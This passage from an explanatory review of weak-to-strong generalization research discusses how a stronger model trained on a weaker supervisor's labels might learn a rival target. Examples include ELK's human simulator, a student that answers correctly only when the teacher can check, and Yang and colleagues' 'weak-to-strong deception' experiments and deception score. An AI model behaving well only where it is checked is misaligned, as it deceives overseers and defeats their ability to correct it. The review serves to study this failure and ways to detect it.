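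If the people make mistakes while labelling, their labels favour the human simulator, because it predicts the mistakes too. Suppose they label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 wrong. The hypothesis that the labels are true answers with 10% random errors gives these labels a probability of about $2^{-469}$. A hypothesis that predicts every mistake gives them a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, the student would have to favour the truthful hypothesis by a factor of more than $2^{469}$ beforehand to prefer it afterwards. With only 100 labels and 10 mistakes, the factor would be about $2^{47}$. The student's initial preference can therefore decide which function it learns when there are few labels, but more labels increasingly favour the function that best predicts the supervisor.

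Better labels rule out some wrong reporters, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it and label what happened, so that a reporter which simulates an ordinary viewer gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could also simulate the best conclusions that anyone could reach using human concepts. It would detect every trick a person could devise, so it would fit these labels too, but it would miss tampering that depends on physics nobody understands.

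Christiano and colleagues then look for a penalty that would make the student prefer the direct translator. The table includes one later proposal, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What training penalizes | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a full model of how people reason. | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of a person stays the same size. |
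| Computation | The predictor has already done most of the translator's work. | Simulating a person may be cheap on the questions used in training. |
| Use of the final predicted video | The translator can use facts that the predictor worked out earlier. | It can be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether the theft will happen. |
| Answers that vary too little | The translator's answers depend on details that people can't see. | The reporter can use those details to choose at random among the answers a person would find plausible. |

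They find the second row the most promising because they can't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make simulation take more computation than translation.

All these failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues' method is to reject a training strategy if they can describe any coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They also think it plausible that the simplest strategy would work, since translating what the predictor knows may be the most natural way to answer questions. Their argument is therefore compatible with the salience argument. It shows that salience is an empirical claim about a particular student, and that the claim could become false as students grow, because a model that understands the world better may have concepts further from those of the people who question it.

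### A Bayesian account of when students copy

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (November 2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, asks why a strong student wouldn't learn to copy its teacher. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences, and most of the typos are ungrammatical, the reader can't learn those errors and learns roughly what a corrected book would have taught.

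In the post's formal version, the student can represent every hypothesis the teacher can, but it may still be unable to copy the teacher, because the teacher's behaviour can be a mixture of hypotheses. The post's example is a teacher that gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. Flips drawn separately from this teacher are a mix of heads and tails. A student with only those two hypotheses can't match that, since neither describes a fair coin. The student must therefore be much stronger than the teacher to be sure of copying it.

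A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair. The teacher predicts only all heads or all tails, so it would never produce a mixed sequence, and a student imitating it would not need a fair-coin hypothesis. The author agreed that the example was poor and explained that the flips stood for independent samples from a language model. The author then offered a case in which 90% of a teacher's samples are aligned and 10% are misaligned. A student that could represent this mixture would learn to misbehave 10% of the time, but one that could represent only "always aligned" and "always misaligned" would learn "always aligned", because that fits the samples better.

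Whether the student learns "aligned" can depend on whether its hypotheses include a mixture of "aligned" and "misaligned". Suppose "aligned" predicts an aligned sample with probability 0.99, "misaligned" predicts one with probability 0.01, and the student sees 100 samples, 90 of them aligned. Between these two, "aligned" fits far better. But a mixture that predicts aligned samples with probability 0.9 gives the data about 1.9 million times the probability that "aligned" does. If the mixture started with a billionth of the weight of "aligned", the student would still favor "aligned" by about 500 to 1. After 200 samples in the same proportions, it would favor the mixture by about 3,500 to 1. The student therefore improves on its teacher only while it has seen too few labels to outweigh the higher initial weight on "aligned".

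This student removes the teacher's occasional misbehaviour because most samples are aligned. If 60% of the samples were misaligned, the same student would become almost entirely misaligned. The account also doesn't explain why the student would learn "aligned" rather than a third hypothesis, "aligned whenever the teacher can check". If the teacher can check every training sample, both hypotheses predict the samples equally well, so the student's initial preference determines which one it learns.

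According to the post, that preference comes mainly from pretraining, so the student moves towards whatever in its pretraining data is closest to the teacher's labels. The student therefore can't be expected to do much better than the best examples in that data. If the data included many of the teacher's outputs, it could also easily learn to copy the teacher. The post allows that a network's architecture also has useful preferences, which might help a student do somewhat better.

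The author proposes treating the teacher's labels as weaker evidence. Each label would shift the odds by a limited amount, and the shifts would shrink so that their combined effect never exceeded a fixed cap. In the example, a cap of a million would leave the student preferring "aligned" to the mixture by at least 1,000 to 1, however many samples it saw. Such a cap would protect whatever preference the student started with, including one for an unwanted target. The author says that the formal details are rushed and that the proposal offers no more hope of superhuman performance or of generalization to different inputs. In the discussion, the author adds that the Bayesian model probably understates the role of gradient descent.

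### Spurious correlations as a measurable rival

Researchers can observe this kind of choice directly if they know what the rival target is. In many image datasets, something irrelevant to the task nearly always accompanies the right answer, which is called a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, the background usually matches the kind of bird. A model that has learned to recognize backgrounds does well on these images but badly on the minority whose background doesn't match, so accuracy on that minority shows whether the model has learned to recognize the birds or the backgrounds.

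*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how the share of minority images affects the student. Let $\eta_\ell$ be that share in the teacher's labelled training data, $\eta_u$ the share in the unlabelled images that the teacher labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ the share in the test. The theory assumes that the task has numerical answers and both models are linear. The right answer depends only on core features, such as the bird, and both models can represent it exactly. But the teacher also uses combinations of core and background features, so noise in its training labels gives it errors that vary with the background.

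The result is simplest when the student has plenty of teacher-labelled images and its background features have nothing in common with the teacher's. Apart from a shared factor, the errors are then

$$\text{teacher: } p_T + s(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + s(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

where $p_T$ is one more than the number of background features that the teacher uses, and $s$ measures how far apart the majority and minority backgrounds are. The student can't reproduce the way the teacher's errors vary with the background, so it learns roughly their average over the unlabelled images. That average is smallest when the unlabelled images have the same mix of backgrounds as the teacher's own training data.

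If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the student always beats its teacher. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels. In Liu and colleagues' example, with $\eta_\ell = 0.4$, $\eta_u = 0.1$ and a balanced test, the student does worse if $s$ exceeds $12.5(p_T - 1)$. The formula may exaggerate this effect because it measures $s$ relative to the variation within each group. Training on both groups also exposes the teacher to the variation between them, which should make its answers more reliable across backgrounds.

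This model has no rival target in the full sense, because the teacher's labels are right on average and numerous enough to determine everything the student learns. The paper's experiments come closer to having one. Liu and colleagues used four image datasets and five pretrained vision models, paired as teachers and students, and trained only the final classifier of each. The original minority share was 5% in two datasets, 0.5% in the third and zero in the fourth.

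Students gained more as the share of minority images in their own data rose, provided the teacher had trained on balanced data. If the teacher had trained on the original, unbalanced data, students gained on all four datasets when their images were equally unbalanced, but the gain shrank as their images became more balanced. This is surprising because balancing the data is the usual way to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious correlation.

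One possible reason is that the targets differ only on minority images, where a biased teacher's labels may match the wrong target more often than the right one. Suppose there are two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, and the teacher labels 95% of majority images correctly. The table shows the share of the teacher's labels that each target would match, given the teacher's accuracy on minority images.

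| Teacher's accuracy on minority images | Minority share of the student's images | Labels that match the bird | Labels that match the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 94.25% | 91.25% |
| 80% | 50% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| 40% | 5% | 92.25% | 93.25% |
| 40% | 50% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

If the teacher's accuracy on minority images is $a$, the bird's lead over the background is $\eta_u(2a-1)$. Adding minority images therefore favors the bird, the intended target, when the teacher labels most of them correctly, and favors the background when it mislabels most of them. With few minority images, the gap is small either way, so the student's own preference has more influence.

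Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which images are in the minority. After ordinary training, they retrain the student on the images it is most confident about, using the teacher's labels and a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily than cross-entropy does. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by an average of 21% relative to ordinary training. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from this loss alone, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, selecting the images also contributed to the improvement.

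When the teacher was biased and the images were balanced, the selection tended to remove minority images. Part of the remedy may therefore be to withhold the labels that favour the rival target. Which target the student learns then depends on its pretrained features, which already represented the objects well in these experiments.

### A student that behaves differently when nobody can check

The hardest rival target to detect is a function that gives the intended answer whenever the teacher can check it and a different answer otherwise. The human simulator is one example, and a student with its own goal could be another. Whether a theorem excludes such functions depends on its premises and on whether training includes inputs for which the teacher can't check the answer.

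Suppose first that they do occur. The right answer is always 0 or 1, and the teacher is correct on 90% of inputs but can't check the other 10%, where it answers ½. Its error is 0.025. Three possible students agree with it on the checkable inputs and differ on the rest:

| Student's answer on uncheckable inputs | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended answer | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
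| The opposite answer | 0.025 | 0.1 | −0.075 |
| ½, like the teacher | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, a convex class that contains the first two students also contains the third, which is their average. Exact minimization selects the third student. This rules out the student that misbehaves when nobody can check, but it also rules out the fully correct student. The same is true of Mulgund and Pabbaraju's version for classification. A training method that rewards confidence would move the student away from ½, but the reward doesn't determine in which direction.

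Exact minimization could favour the correct student if every student in the class had to use the same weights for checkable and uncheckable inputs, because it would learn those weights from the checkable ones. But that assumes the student can't represent the difference between the two kinds of input, and a capable language model probably can.

Robustness, as Lang and colleagues define it, can exclude the second student without excluding the first. If a checkable input has an uncheckable neighbour with the same intended label, the second student gives the two inputs different answers, so it isn't robust there. Their bound for inputs the teacher never labelled works the same way, and it comes closer than any other result in this literature to excluding such a student.

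It does so only if the neighbourhoods cross the boundary between what the teacher can check and what it can't. A paraphrase of a question about a million lines of code is still about a million lines of code, so a student could be perfectly robust to paraphrase and still treat every such question differently from questions about shorter code. If neighbours were only paraphrases, expansion would fail because no checkable question would be a neighbour of an uncheckable one. The bound for labelled inputs also allows rare exceptions to robustness. If the teacher's error is 20% and the student isn't robust on 1% of inputs, the bound rises by less than 0.007.

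If uncheckable inputs never occur in training, almost none of the theorems apply to how the student answers them. Liu and colleagues do test on a different distribution, but only the proportions of the two groups change, and the core features determine the right answer in both groups.

In the linear models, it is possible to work out what training does. Suppose the student's function is $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$, and one feature, $\phi_c$, is zero unless the input is uncheckable. With squared loss, each step of gradient descent changes the weight on that feature in proportion to

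$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_T(x) - f_S(x))\,\phi_c(x)\big]$$

Training never changes the weight on $\phi_c$, because $\phi_c$ is zero on every training input. If the weight starts at zero, as all the output weights do in Medvedev and colleagues' students, the student never learns to use the feature. If pretraining has set the weight to some other value, it stays there however many labels the teacher provides.

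## Can a supervisor tell improvement from movement towards another target?

The misfit theorem describes a student whose only objective is to minimize its misfit, which is its disagreement with the teacher's labels. A student may also favour some function of its own, as a pretrained model usually does. Its misfit then includes both the parts of the teacher's answers that it couldn't fit and its movement towards that function.

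### A student with a target of its own

Let $g$ be the student's own target, and suppose that training finds the function $f$ in the student's class that minimizes

$$d(f, f_T) + \lambda\, d(f, g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards $g$. A penalty for moving away from pretrained weights has this form if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

In the earlier example with three coin flips, the intended target was $(1, 1, 0)$, the rival $(1, -1, 0)$ and the teacher $(1, 0, 0.5)$, and the student could use only the first two flips. Without a pull, the student learned $(1, 0, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a student pulled towards the intended target learns $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and has an error of 0.25, while a student pulled towards the rival learns $(1, -0.5, 0)$ and has an error of 2.25. The teacher's error is 1.25 and the misfit is 0.5 in both cases, but the gain is 1 for the first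 student and −1 for the second.

To find the minimizer in general, complete the square:

$$d(f, f_T) + \lambda\, d(f, g) = (1+\lambda)\, d(f, m) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, d(f_T, g), \qquad m = \frac{f_T + \lambda g}{1+\lambda}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $f$, so the student is the function in its class closest to $m$, a blend of the teacher and the student's own target. If the class is flat and contains $g$, this works out to

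$$f_S = \frac{P f_T + \lambda g}{1+\lambda}$$

where $P f_T$ is what the student would have learned without the pull.

The theorem assumes that the student is the closest function in its class to the teacher, which is false here. The theorem still holds if we treat $m$ as the teacher, but $m$ can be much worse than the real teacher. With the pull towards the rival, the error of $m$ is 2.31.

The misfit is now

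$$d(f_S, f_T) = d(Pf_T, f_T) + \left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 d(Pf_T, g)$$

It depends on how strong the pull is and how far away $g$ is, but not on whether $g$ is the intended target.

| Strength of pull $\lambda$ | Misfit | Error if the pull is towards the intended target | Error if it is towards the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
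| 9 | 1.06 | 0.01 | 3.61 |

A pull towards the rival cancels the gain once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.13.

A supervisor could detect this kind of pull without true labels by training a copy of the student on all-zero labels. A student without a pull would learn to answer zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the copy would learn half of its own target, $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ or $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. The test assumes that the pull does not depend on the labels. It shows the direction of the pull, but the supervisor still has to know whether that direction is right.

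### Choosing a student by its misfit

Charikar and colleagues suggest using misfit to choose between students. Suppose a developer has trained the same strong model separately on the labels of several teachers and wants to deploy the most accurate student. By their Theorem 2, each student's error is at most its teacher's error minus the misfit, apart from the error terms. The developer would compute this difference for each student and pick the student with the lowest value.

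On Lipop, one of the molecular datasets, the rule worked well. The student with the lowest score, 0.90, also had the lowest true error, 1.07, and the rankings of all eight students by score and by true error differ only in three swapped pairs of adjacent students. The rule also selected the best student on ESOL. On FreeSolv, it selected the fourth-best student, with an error of 5.00, while the best had an error of 3.84.

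The rule requires the teacher's true error, which can't be measured without true labels. A supervisor who has those labels can usually score the students on them directly, so the rule is mainly useful when the teachers' errors are already known from earlier tests.

The rule also depends on the theorem's premises. In the table above, subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error of 1.25 gives the same score for both directions of pull. At $\lambda = 9$ the score is 0.19, which looks excellent, but the student's error could be 0.01 or 3.61, depending on the direction. Charikar and colleagues' experiments compared students of different teachers, not students with different pulls. A developer who used the rule to choose between students that leaned towards the rival would select the one that leaned furthest.

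### What unlabelled data can't determine

Li and Cai work out exactly which information is missing. For any teacher and student, expanding the squares gives

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\,f_T(x)^2 - \mathbb{E}\,f_S(x)^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\,(f_T(x) - f_S(x))\big]$$

A supervisor can calculate the first two terms from the models' answers. The last term depends on the intended target only through one number, the target's average product with the disagreement between the models. This is algebra, so it also holds for a student with a pull towards another target.

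For the student $(1, 0.5, 0)$ in the coin example, the first two terms cancel. If the target is $(a, b, c)$, the gain is $b - c$. The student therefore has a gain of 1 if the supervisors want $(1, 1, 0)$ and −1 if they want $(1, -1, 0)$, although every observable answer is the same in both cases. Targets with the same $b - c$ form an equivalence class because they imply the same gain, even if they differ in other ways.

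Li and Cai prove a version of this for a developer who trains one linear student on a weighted mixture of several teachers' labels. Two targets imply the same gains for every mixture exactly when, for each teacher, they have the same average product with the part of that teacher's labels that the student drops. The choice of mixture depends instead on the target's average product with the differences between the students that the teachers would produce.

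So a developer who knows the gain may still not know which student is best. In one of their examples, the student can use the first two flips, the teachers are $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1, -1)$, and the target is either $(0.5, 0, 0)$ or $(-0.5, 0, 0)$. The student can represent both targets, so the gain equals the misfit, which is 1 for each teacher. But the two students' errors are 3.25 and 7.25 if the target is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, and they swap if it is $(-0.5, 0, 0)$.

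A supervisor can't use agreement between teachers to tell improvement from movement towards another target. The difference between two teachers' labels is the difference between their errors, so any error they share cancels out. If some function $h$ were added to the target, every teacher's error would change by $-h$, but their labels would stay the same. A supervisor can therefore learn how each teacher's error differs from the average error, but not what the average error is.

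Even a supervisor who knows each teacher's true error may be unable to tell whether the student has improved. Li and Cai construct a case with one teacher that sees only the first flip and another that sees only the second. Each fits its own flip perfectly. The target is either $(1, 1, 2)$ or $(1, 1, -2)$, and each teacher's error is 5 under both. The student can learn only multiples of $(1, -1, 2)$, so it also uses the third flip. When it trains on the first teacher's labels, its misfit is 0.83, and Charikar and colleagues' rule gives it a score of 4.17. Its actual error is 4.83 under the first target, slightly better than its teacher's, and 7.5 under the second, which is much worse. The student's advantage comes from using the third flip, but the teachers' labels can't show whether it uses that flip correctly, because neither teacher sees it.

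### How many true labels are enough?

Since so little is missing, a modest number of true labels can supply it. To find out whether a student is better than its teacher, the number needed is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the gain or loss, $\sigma$ is the noise in the labels and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of getting the sign wrong. Halving the gain quadruples the number of labels. The size of the student doesn't appear in the formula.

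Checking several mixtures at once takes more labels if they raise different questions. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the questions were duplicates, about 100 labels were enough to get every sign right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 questions or 256. When the questions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

When $n$ true labels are used to choose the best mixture of $m$ teachers, the expected excess error is at most $v^2(m-1)/n$, where $v^2$ limits the average squared label at any input. With five teachers and $v^2 = 1$, 400 labels keep the expected excess error to at most 0.01. In a simulation, choosing teachers by accuracy alone was a poor substitute for choosing the mixture this way. When the teachers' errors were structured, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34.

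These results are for squared loss and linear students, and all the experiments use artificial data. For a language model that trains all its layers, the formula for the gain still holds for any one trained student under squared loss, but the results about mixtures don't carry over.

### What more teachers can add

With at least three teachers, a supervisor can do without most of the true labels under a strong assumption. The assumption is that each teacher's answers are a multiple of the intended target plus an error that is uncorrelated with the answers of students trained by the other teachers. Then, apart from degenerate cases, the teachers' and students' answers determine everything needed to choose a mixture except the overall scale of the target. A supervisor can estimate this scale from true labels, and the expected excess error is then at most $v^2/n$, however many teachers there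 are.

The missing scale can be negative, so the same answers are compatible with a target and with its exact opposite. Without any true labels, a supervisor couldn't rule out that all the teachers had the target reversed.

Unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption either. Suppose three teachers all give the second flip a weight of −0.2, when the intended weight is 1, and otherwise make unrelated mistakes. Their shared part, $(1, -0.2, 0)$, satisfies the assumption perfectly if we take it to be the target. A supervisor who relied on the assumption would then choose the student closest to the teachers' consensus, which leans towards the rival. Adding more teachers of the same kind would make the consensus clearer but would not correct it.

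### Deciding which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use true labels differently, to train a small network called a trust function that picks out the teacher's most reliable labels. The teacher first answers questions from a labelled reference set, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. The network then learns to predict the mark, as a score between 0 and 1, from the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of the answer.

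The reference questions should have the same format as the new ones, because the scores became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the network on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and used it on five other datasets, where 98% of the labels it selected were right. For chess, they used labelled puzzles from the same collection.

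On competition mathematics, filtering answers with the trust function improved the student's score only slightly. The function was trained on the MATH dataset and then selected answers to harder problems, and 69% of the selected answers were right. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 26.6% after training on them, compared with 26.0% after training on unfiltered answers and 27.4% after training on true labels.

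A developer also has to decide how high a score is high enough. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small set of true labels from the new task for this. If a share $r$ of the $n$ selected labels in that set is wrong, then for a threshold fixed in advance, the true share is at most

$$r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the selected labels are wrong, a developer would need at least 150 of them with no mistakes. In their test, the threshold for this 10% limit kept 16.1% of the teacher's labels. They chose it from several candidates without correcting for the number they had tried, so the guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests.

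Cleaner labels don't remove a student's own pull, but they make the errors it causes easier to detect. If the teacher in the coin example were perfect, a student with an equal pull towards the rival would learn $(1, 0, 0)$, which has an error of 1 instead of the 0 it would have had without the pull. The misfit would also be 1, and the supervisor would know that all of it was error, because any disagreement with a perfect teacher is a mistake. Filtering makes this approximately true for real labels. If 98% of the selected labels are right and the student disagrees with 10% of them, its error rate on those inputs must be between 8% and 12%.

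This does not cover the inputs that the filter removed, which may be the ones that matter. On chess, the trust function mostly kept easier puzzles. If the intended and rival targets differ mainly on hard inputs, filtering removes the labels that would distinguish them.

The chess experiments also show the value of an independent check. Some of the teacher's moves had high trust scores but differed from the dataset's answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess engine, to compare each of these moves with the dataset's answer, and it often rated the teacher's move higher. When they replaced these moves, about 5% of the labels, with the dataset's answers, the largest student's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. The drop is small, but Stockfish's ratings show that a supervisor with only the dataset's answers would have counted some good moves as mistakes.

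### Which inputs to check

A student and teacher make the same error when they give the same answer, so any gain must come from inputs on which they differ. A supervisor can find those inputs without true labels. In the coin example, the student $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and its teacher differ whenever the second and third flips differ. On every such input, the student's squared error is 2 lower than the teacher's for the intended target and 2 higher for the rival, so one true label would be enough to tell the two targets apart.

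Checking only the disagreements still saves many labels with real models. Suppose the student and teacher disagree on 10% of a large set of yes-or-no questions. A supervisor gets true labels for 100 randomly chosen disagreements, and the student is right on 70 of them. The student's accuracy on the whole set is then about 4 percentage points higher than the teacher's, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the supervisor had chosen the 100 questions from the whole set, only about 10 would have been disagreements, and the standard error would have been about 3 points.

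A student can still improve overall while moving towards a rival target, as in the example with two hard patterns. To detect this, someone must first think of the possible rival. The supervisor then needs true labels on inputs where the rival and the intended target give different answers, whether or not the student agrees with its teacher on those inputs.

Random checks are unlikely to find rare cases. If one input in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, 1,000 randomly chosen labels miss that kind entirely with a probability of about 90%, and it takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including one. Li and Cai show that this sets a floor on what random labels can achieve. If inputs of kind $\ell$ have frequency $p_\ell$, and the target there can be as large as $B_\ell$, then even noiseless labels leave a worst-case excess error of

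$$\sum_\ell p_\ell B_\ell^2 (1-p_\ell)^n$$

The last factor is the probability that a random sample of $n$ labelled inputs includes none of that kind. A supervisor who can recognize these rare inputs should look for them instead of waiting for them to turn up.

The labels should also cover the kinds of input people will give the student. In Liu and colleagues' theory of spurious correlations, a student trained on a limited number of teacher labels has an extra error that grows with the square of the difference between the minority group's share of the training data and its share of the test data. A supervisor who checks the student only on inputs with the same mix as the training data would not see that increase.

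All of this assumes that the true labels are right on average at every input. Li and Cai point out that if the people who supply them share a bias, the labels identify the intended target plus that bias, and collecting more labels doesn't separate the two. In Christiano and colleagues' example of the vault, someone would have to go inside to check that the diamond is safe, because asking more people to watch the same misleading video would only confirm that it looks safe.

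## What happened when students were trained with conflicting objectives?

The coin examples show that a second target can make a student worse than its teacher, but they don't show which questions a language model would get wrong as a result. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) investigated this by training language models on a weaker model's labels and a conflicting objective at the same time. They worry about what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a student behaves well on questions its teacher understands, where a supervisor could notice a mistake, but badly on questions that only the student understands.

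### One student, three losses

Yang and colleagues intended the student to learn harmlessness. Each example in their dataset, CAI-Harmless, is a prompt with two replies, one marked as preferable. They split the data into three sets of 4,000 examples. They trained the teacher on the first set with its true labels, and trained a separate copy of the student model on the same data to serve as the strong ceiling. The teacher then labelled the second set for the student, and the third was the test set.

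The first experiments were in reward modelling. A model scores two replies, and the difference between the scores determines $M(x)$, the probability the model assigns to the preferable reply being better. The model is right if $M(x)$ is at least 0.5. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities, so its labels also showed how confident the teacher was. The teachers were the four sizes of GPT-2. The students were larger GPT-2 models and two models from Meta's OPT family, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

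Each student was trained in three versions. In the table, $M_T$ and $M_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy with the label as its first argument.

| Version | What training minimizes |
|---|---|
| No conflict | $\text{CE}(M_T, M_S)$ |
| Explicit conflict | $\text{CE}(M_T, M_S)$, plus $-\alpha\log(1-M_S)$ wherever $M_S < 0.5$ |
| Implicit conflict | $\text{CE}(M_T, M_S)$, plus $-\log M_S$ on 4,000 correctly labelled examples about helpfulness |

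The explicit conflict represents a second supervisor who wants harmful replies. Once the student prefers the harmful reply, the extra term rewards it for preferring that reply more strongly. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. Calculating the extra term requires the true label, so the term gives the student information that the teacher's labels don't contain. The implicit conflict is more realistic because developers want models to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims clash when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

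With either extra term, the student is no longer a projection of its teacher, so the misfit theorems don't guarantee that it improves.

### The conflict tax and the deception score

Yang and colleagues use the term "conflict tax" for the harmlessness a student loses when it is also trained on a conflicting objective. They measure it by the test examples that a student trained without the conflict gets right and a student trained with it gets wrong.

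They then sort these examples by which models know the answer. A model counts as knowing an answer if it gives the preferable reply a probability of at least 0.75. To determine what the stronger model knows, they use its ceiling copy, which was trained on true labels. The deception score is the share of the conflict tax that falls on examples the ceiling copy knows and the teacher doesn't.

Suppose the no-conflict student gets 900 test examples right, and adding a conflict makes it get 60 of them wrong:

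| Who knows the answer | Right without the conflict | Wrong with the conflict | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Ceiling model only | 200 | 27 | 13.5% |
| Teacher only | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Neither | 60 | 17 | 28% |

The deception score is 27/60, or 0.45.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, because they think examples known only to the stronger model should be the last ones the student gets wrong. But if the 60 mistakes had been spread evenly over the 900 examples, the score would still have been 200/900, or 0.22. The score also doesn't measure how likely a mistake is in each group. In the example, mistakes are most likely where neither model knows the answer, which is where Yang and colleagues would want them to occur first.

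### More capable students had higher scores

In reward modelling, most students were more accurate on harmlessness than their teachers, in some cases even when the objectives conflicted. The deception scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. Yang and colleagues plot the scores for individual pairs without tabulating them, but they report that the score consistently rose as the student became stronger and fell as the teacher became stronger, with the other model held fixed.

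They repeated the experiment with preference optimization, which directly trains a language model to favour one reply over another. Their main method, SimPO, raises the average log probability per token of the preferred reply relative to the other. The training signal now included only which reply the teacher preferred, not how confident the teacher was. They also added Mistral-7B as the strongest student, and the deception scores followed the same trend.

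The gains in accuracy were much less reliable. Students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their teachers, and students of better teachers didn't consistently outperform theirs. A supervisor therefore couldn't assume these students would have beaten their teachers without the conflict.

Yang and colleagues made several checks:

- They moved the cutoff for knowing an answer from 0.75 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. The scores changed slightly, but the trend remained.
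- Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered the scores in preference optimization.
- Another preference method, DPO, also produced positive scores.
- Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters showed the same trend. A comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters led Yang and colleagues to conclude that capability matters more than size.
- A small test replaced harmlessness with honesty, which meant declining to answer unanswerable questions. It used 400 examples in each set, with 2,000 examples about helpfulness as the conflict, and again found positive scores.

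Each result comes from a single training run because of the cost, so small differences between pairs may be noise. The trend across many pairs is more convincing.

### Where the loss allows mistakes

One question in the paper's abstract is whether strong models "deliberately make mistakes" that their teachers can't recognize. The deception score measures where mistakes fall, and that pattern could have causes other than intent. In the explicit version, the loss itself rewards mistakes on examples the teacher doesn't know.

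To see this, take one training example that the student currently gets wrong. Its loss is

$$-M_T\log M_S - (1-M_T+\alpha)\log(1-M_S)$$

which is lowest at $M_S = M_T/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this point is below 0.5 only if the teacher's probability is below 0.75. If the teacher gives the right reply a probability of 0.6, a student that starts out wrong can settle at 0.4 and remain wrong. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the loss keeps pushing the student upwards until it is right.

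The limit of 0.75 is also the cutoff below which the teacher counts as not knowing the answer. So on the training examples, a student that fits each label separately can remain wrong only where the teacher doesn't know the answer. This can happen without the student trying to avoid detection or having any information about the teacher beyond the labels. A real network shares its weights between examples and may not reach the minimum, but similar test examples should show a similar pattern. Raising the cutoff to 0.80 or 0.85 doesn't rule out this explanation, because every example below 0.75 still counts as unknown to the teacher.

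A similar argument applies to preference optimization with an explicit conflict. When the teacher chose the right reply, SimPO pushes a mistaken student towards that reply more strongly than the conflict term pushes it away. When the teacher chose the wrong reply, both terms push the student towards that reply. In that case, the teacher assigns the right reply a probability below 0.5, so the example counts as unknown to the teacher.

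The implicit conflict has no such built-in limit, but it may affect the same examples. One case that Yang and colleagues describe is a prompt asking how to steal electricity, with GPT-2 as the teacher and Mistral-7B as the student. The models gave the harmless reply these probabilities:

| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.43 |
| Ceiling model | 0.99 |
| Student without the conflict | 0.53 |
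| Student with the helpfulness data | 0.30 |

The student only slightly favored the right answer before the conflict, giving it a probability of 0.53, which then fell to 0.30. The same shift in log-odds would have lowered a probability of 0.95 only to 0.88. If the helpfulness data shifted all the student's answers by about the same amount, only the uncertain ones would flip. A student trained on a teacher's labels is likely to be least certain where those labels were uncertain or wrong.

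The ceiling model's 0.99 also doesn't show that the student knew the answer, because it measures what the same pretrained model could do after training on true labels, which the student never received for harmlessness. To test whether the teacher's knowledge affects the student's mistakes, one could compare examples on which the no-conflict student was equally confident. If the student still failed more often where the teacher didn't know the answer, the student's uncertainty couldn't explain the difference.

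### Why the score rises with the capability gap

Yang and colleagues considered whether the deception score rises with stronger students because a more capable ceiling model knows more answers, which puts more examples in the group that raises the score. They used GPT-2-XL as the teacher for three increasingly strong students, and compared the score with the share of all test examples that only the ceiling model knew. The score grew faster than that share, especially when the conflict was explicit. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

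That conclusion depends on how one measures growth. Suppose the teacher doesn't know 30% of the answers, and the conflict tax always falls evenly on those examples. If the ceiling model knows 40% of them, the critical group makes up 12% of the test and the deception score is 0.4. If it knows 80%, the group makes up 24% and the score is 0.8. The score has risen by 40 percentage points and the group by only 12, but both have doubled, and the student is no more inclined to fail on that group. To support Yang and colleagues' conclusion, the score would therefore have to grow faster than the group in relative terms.

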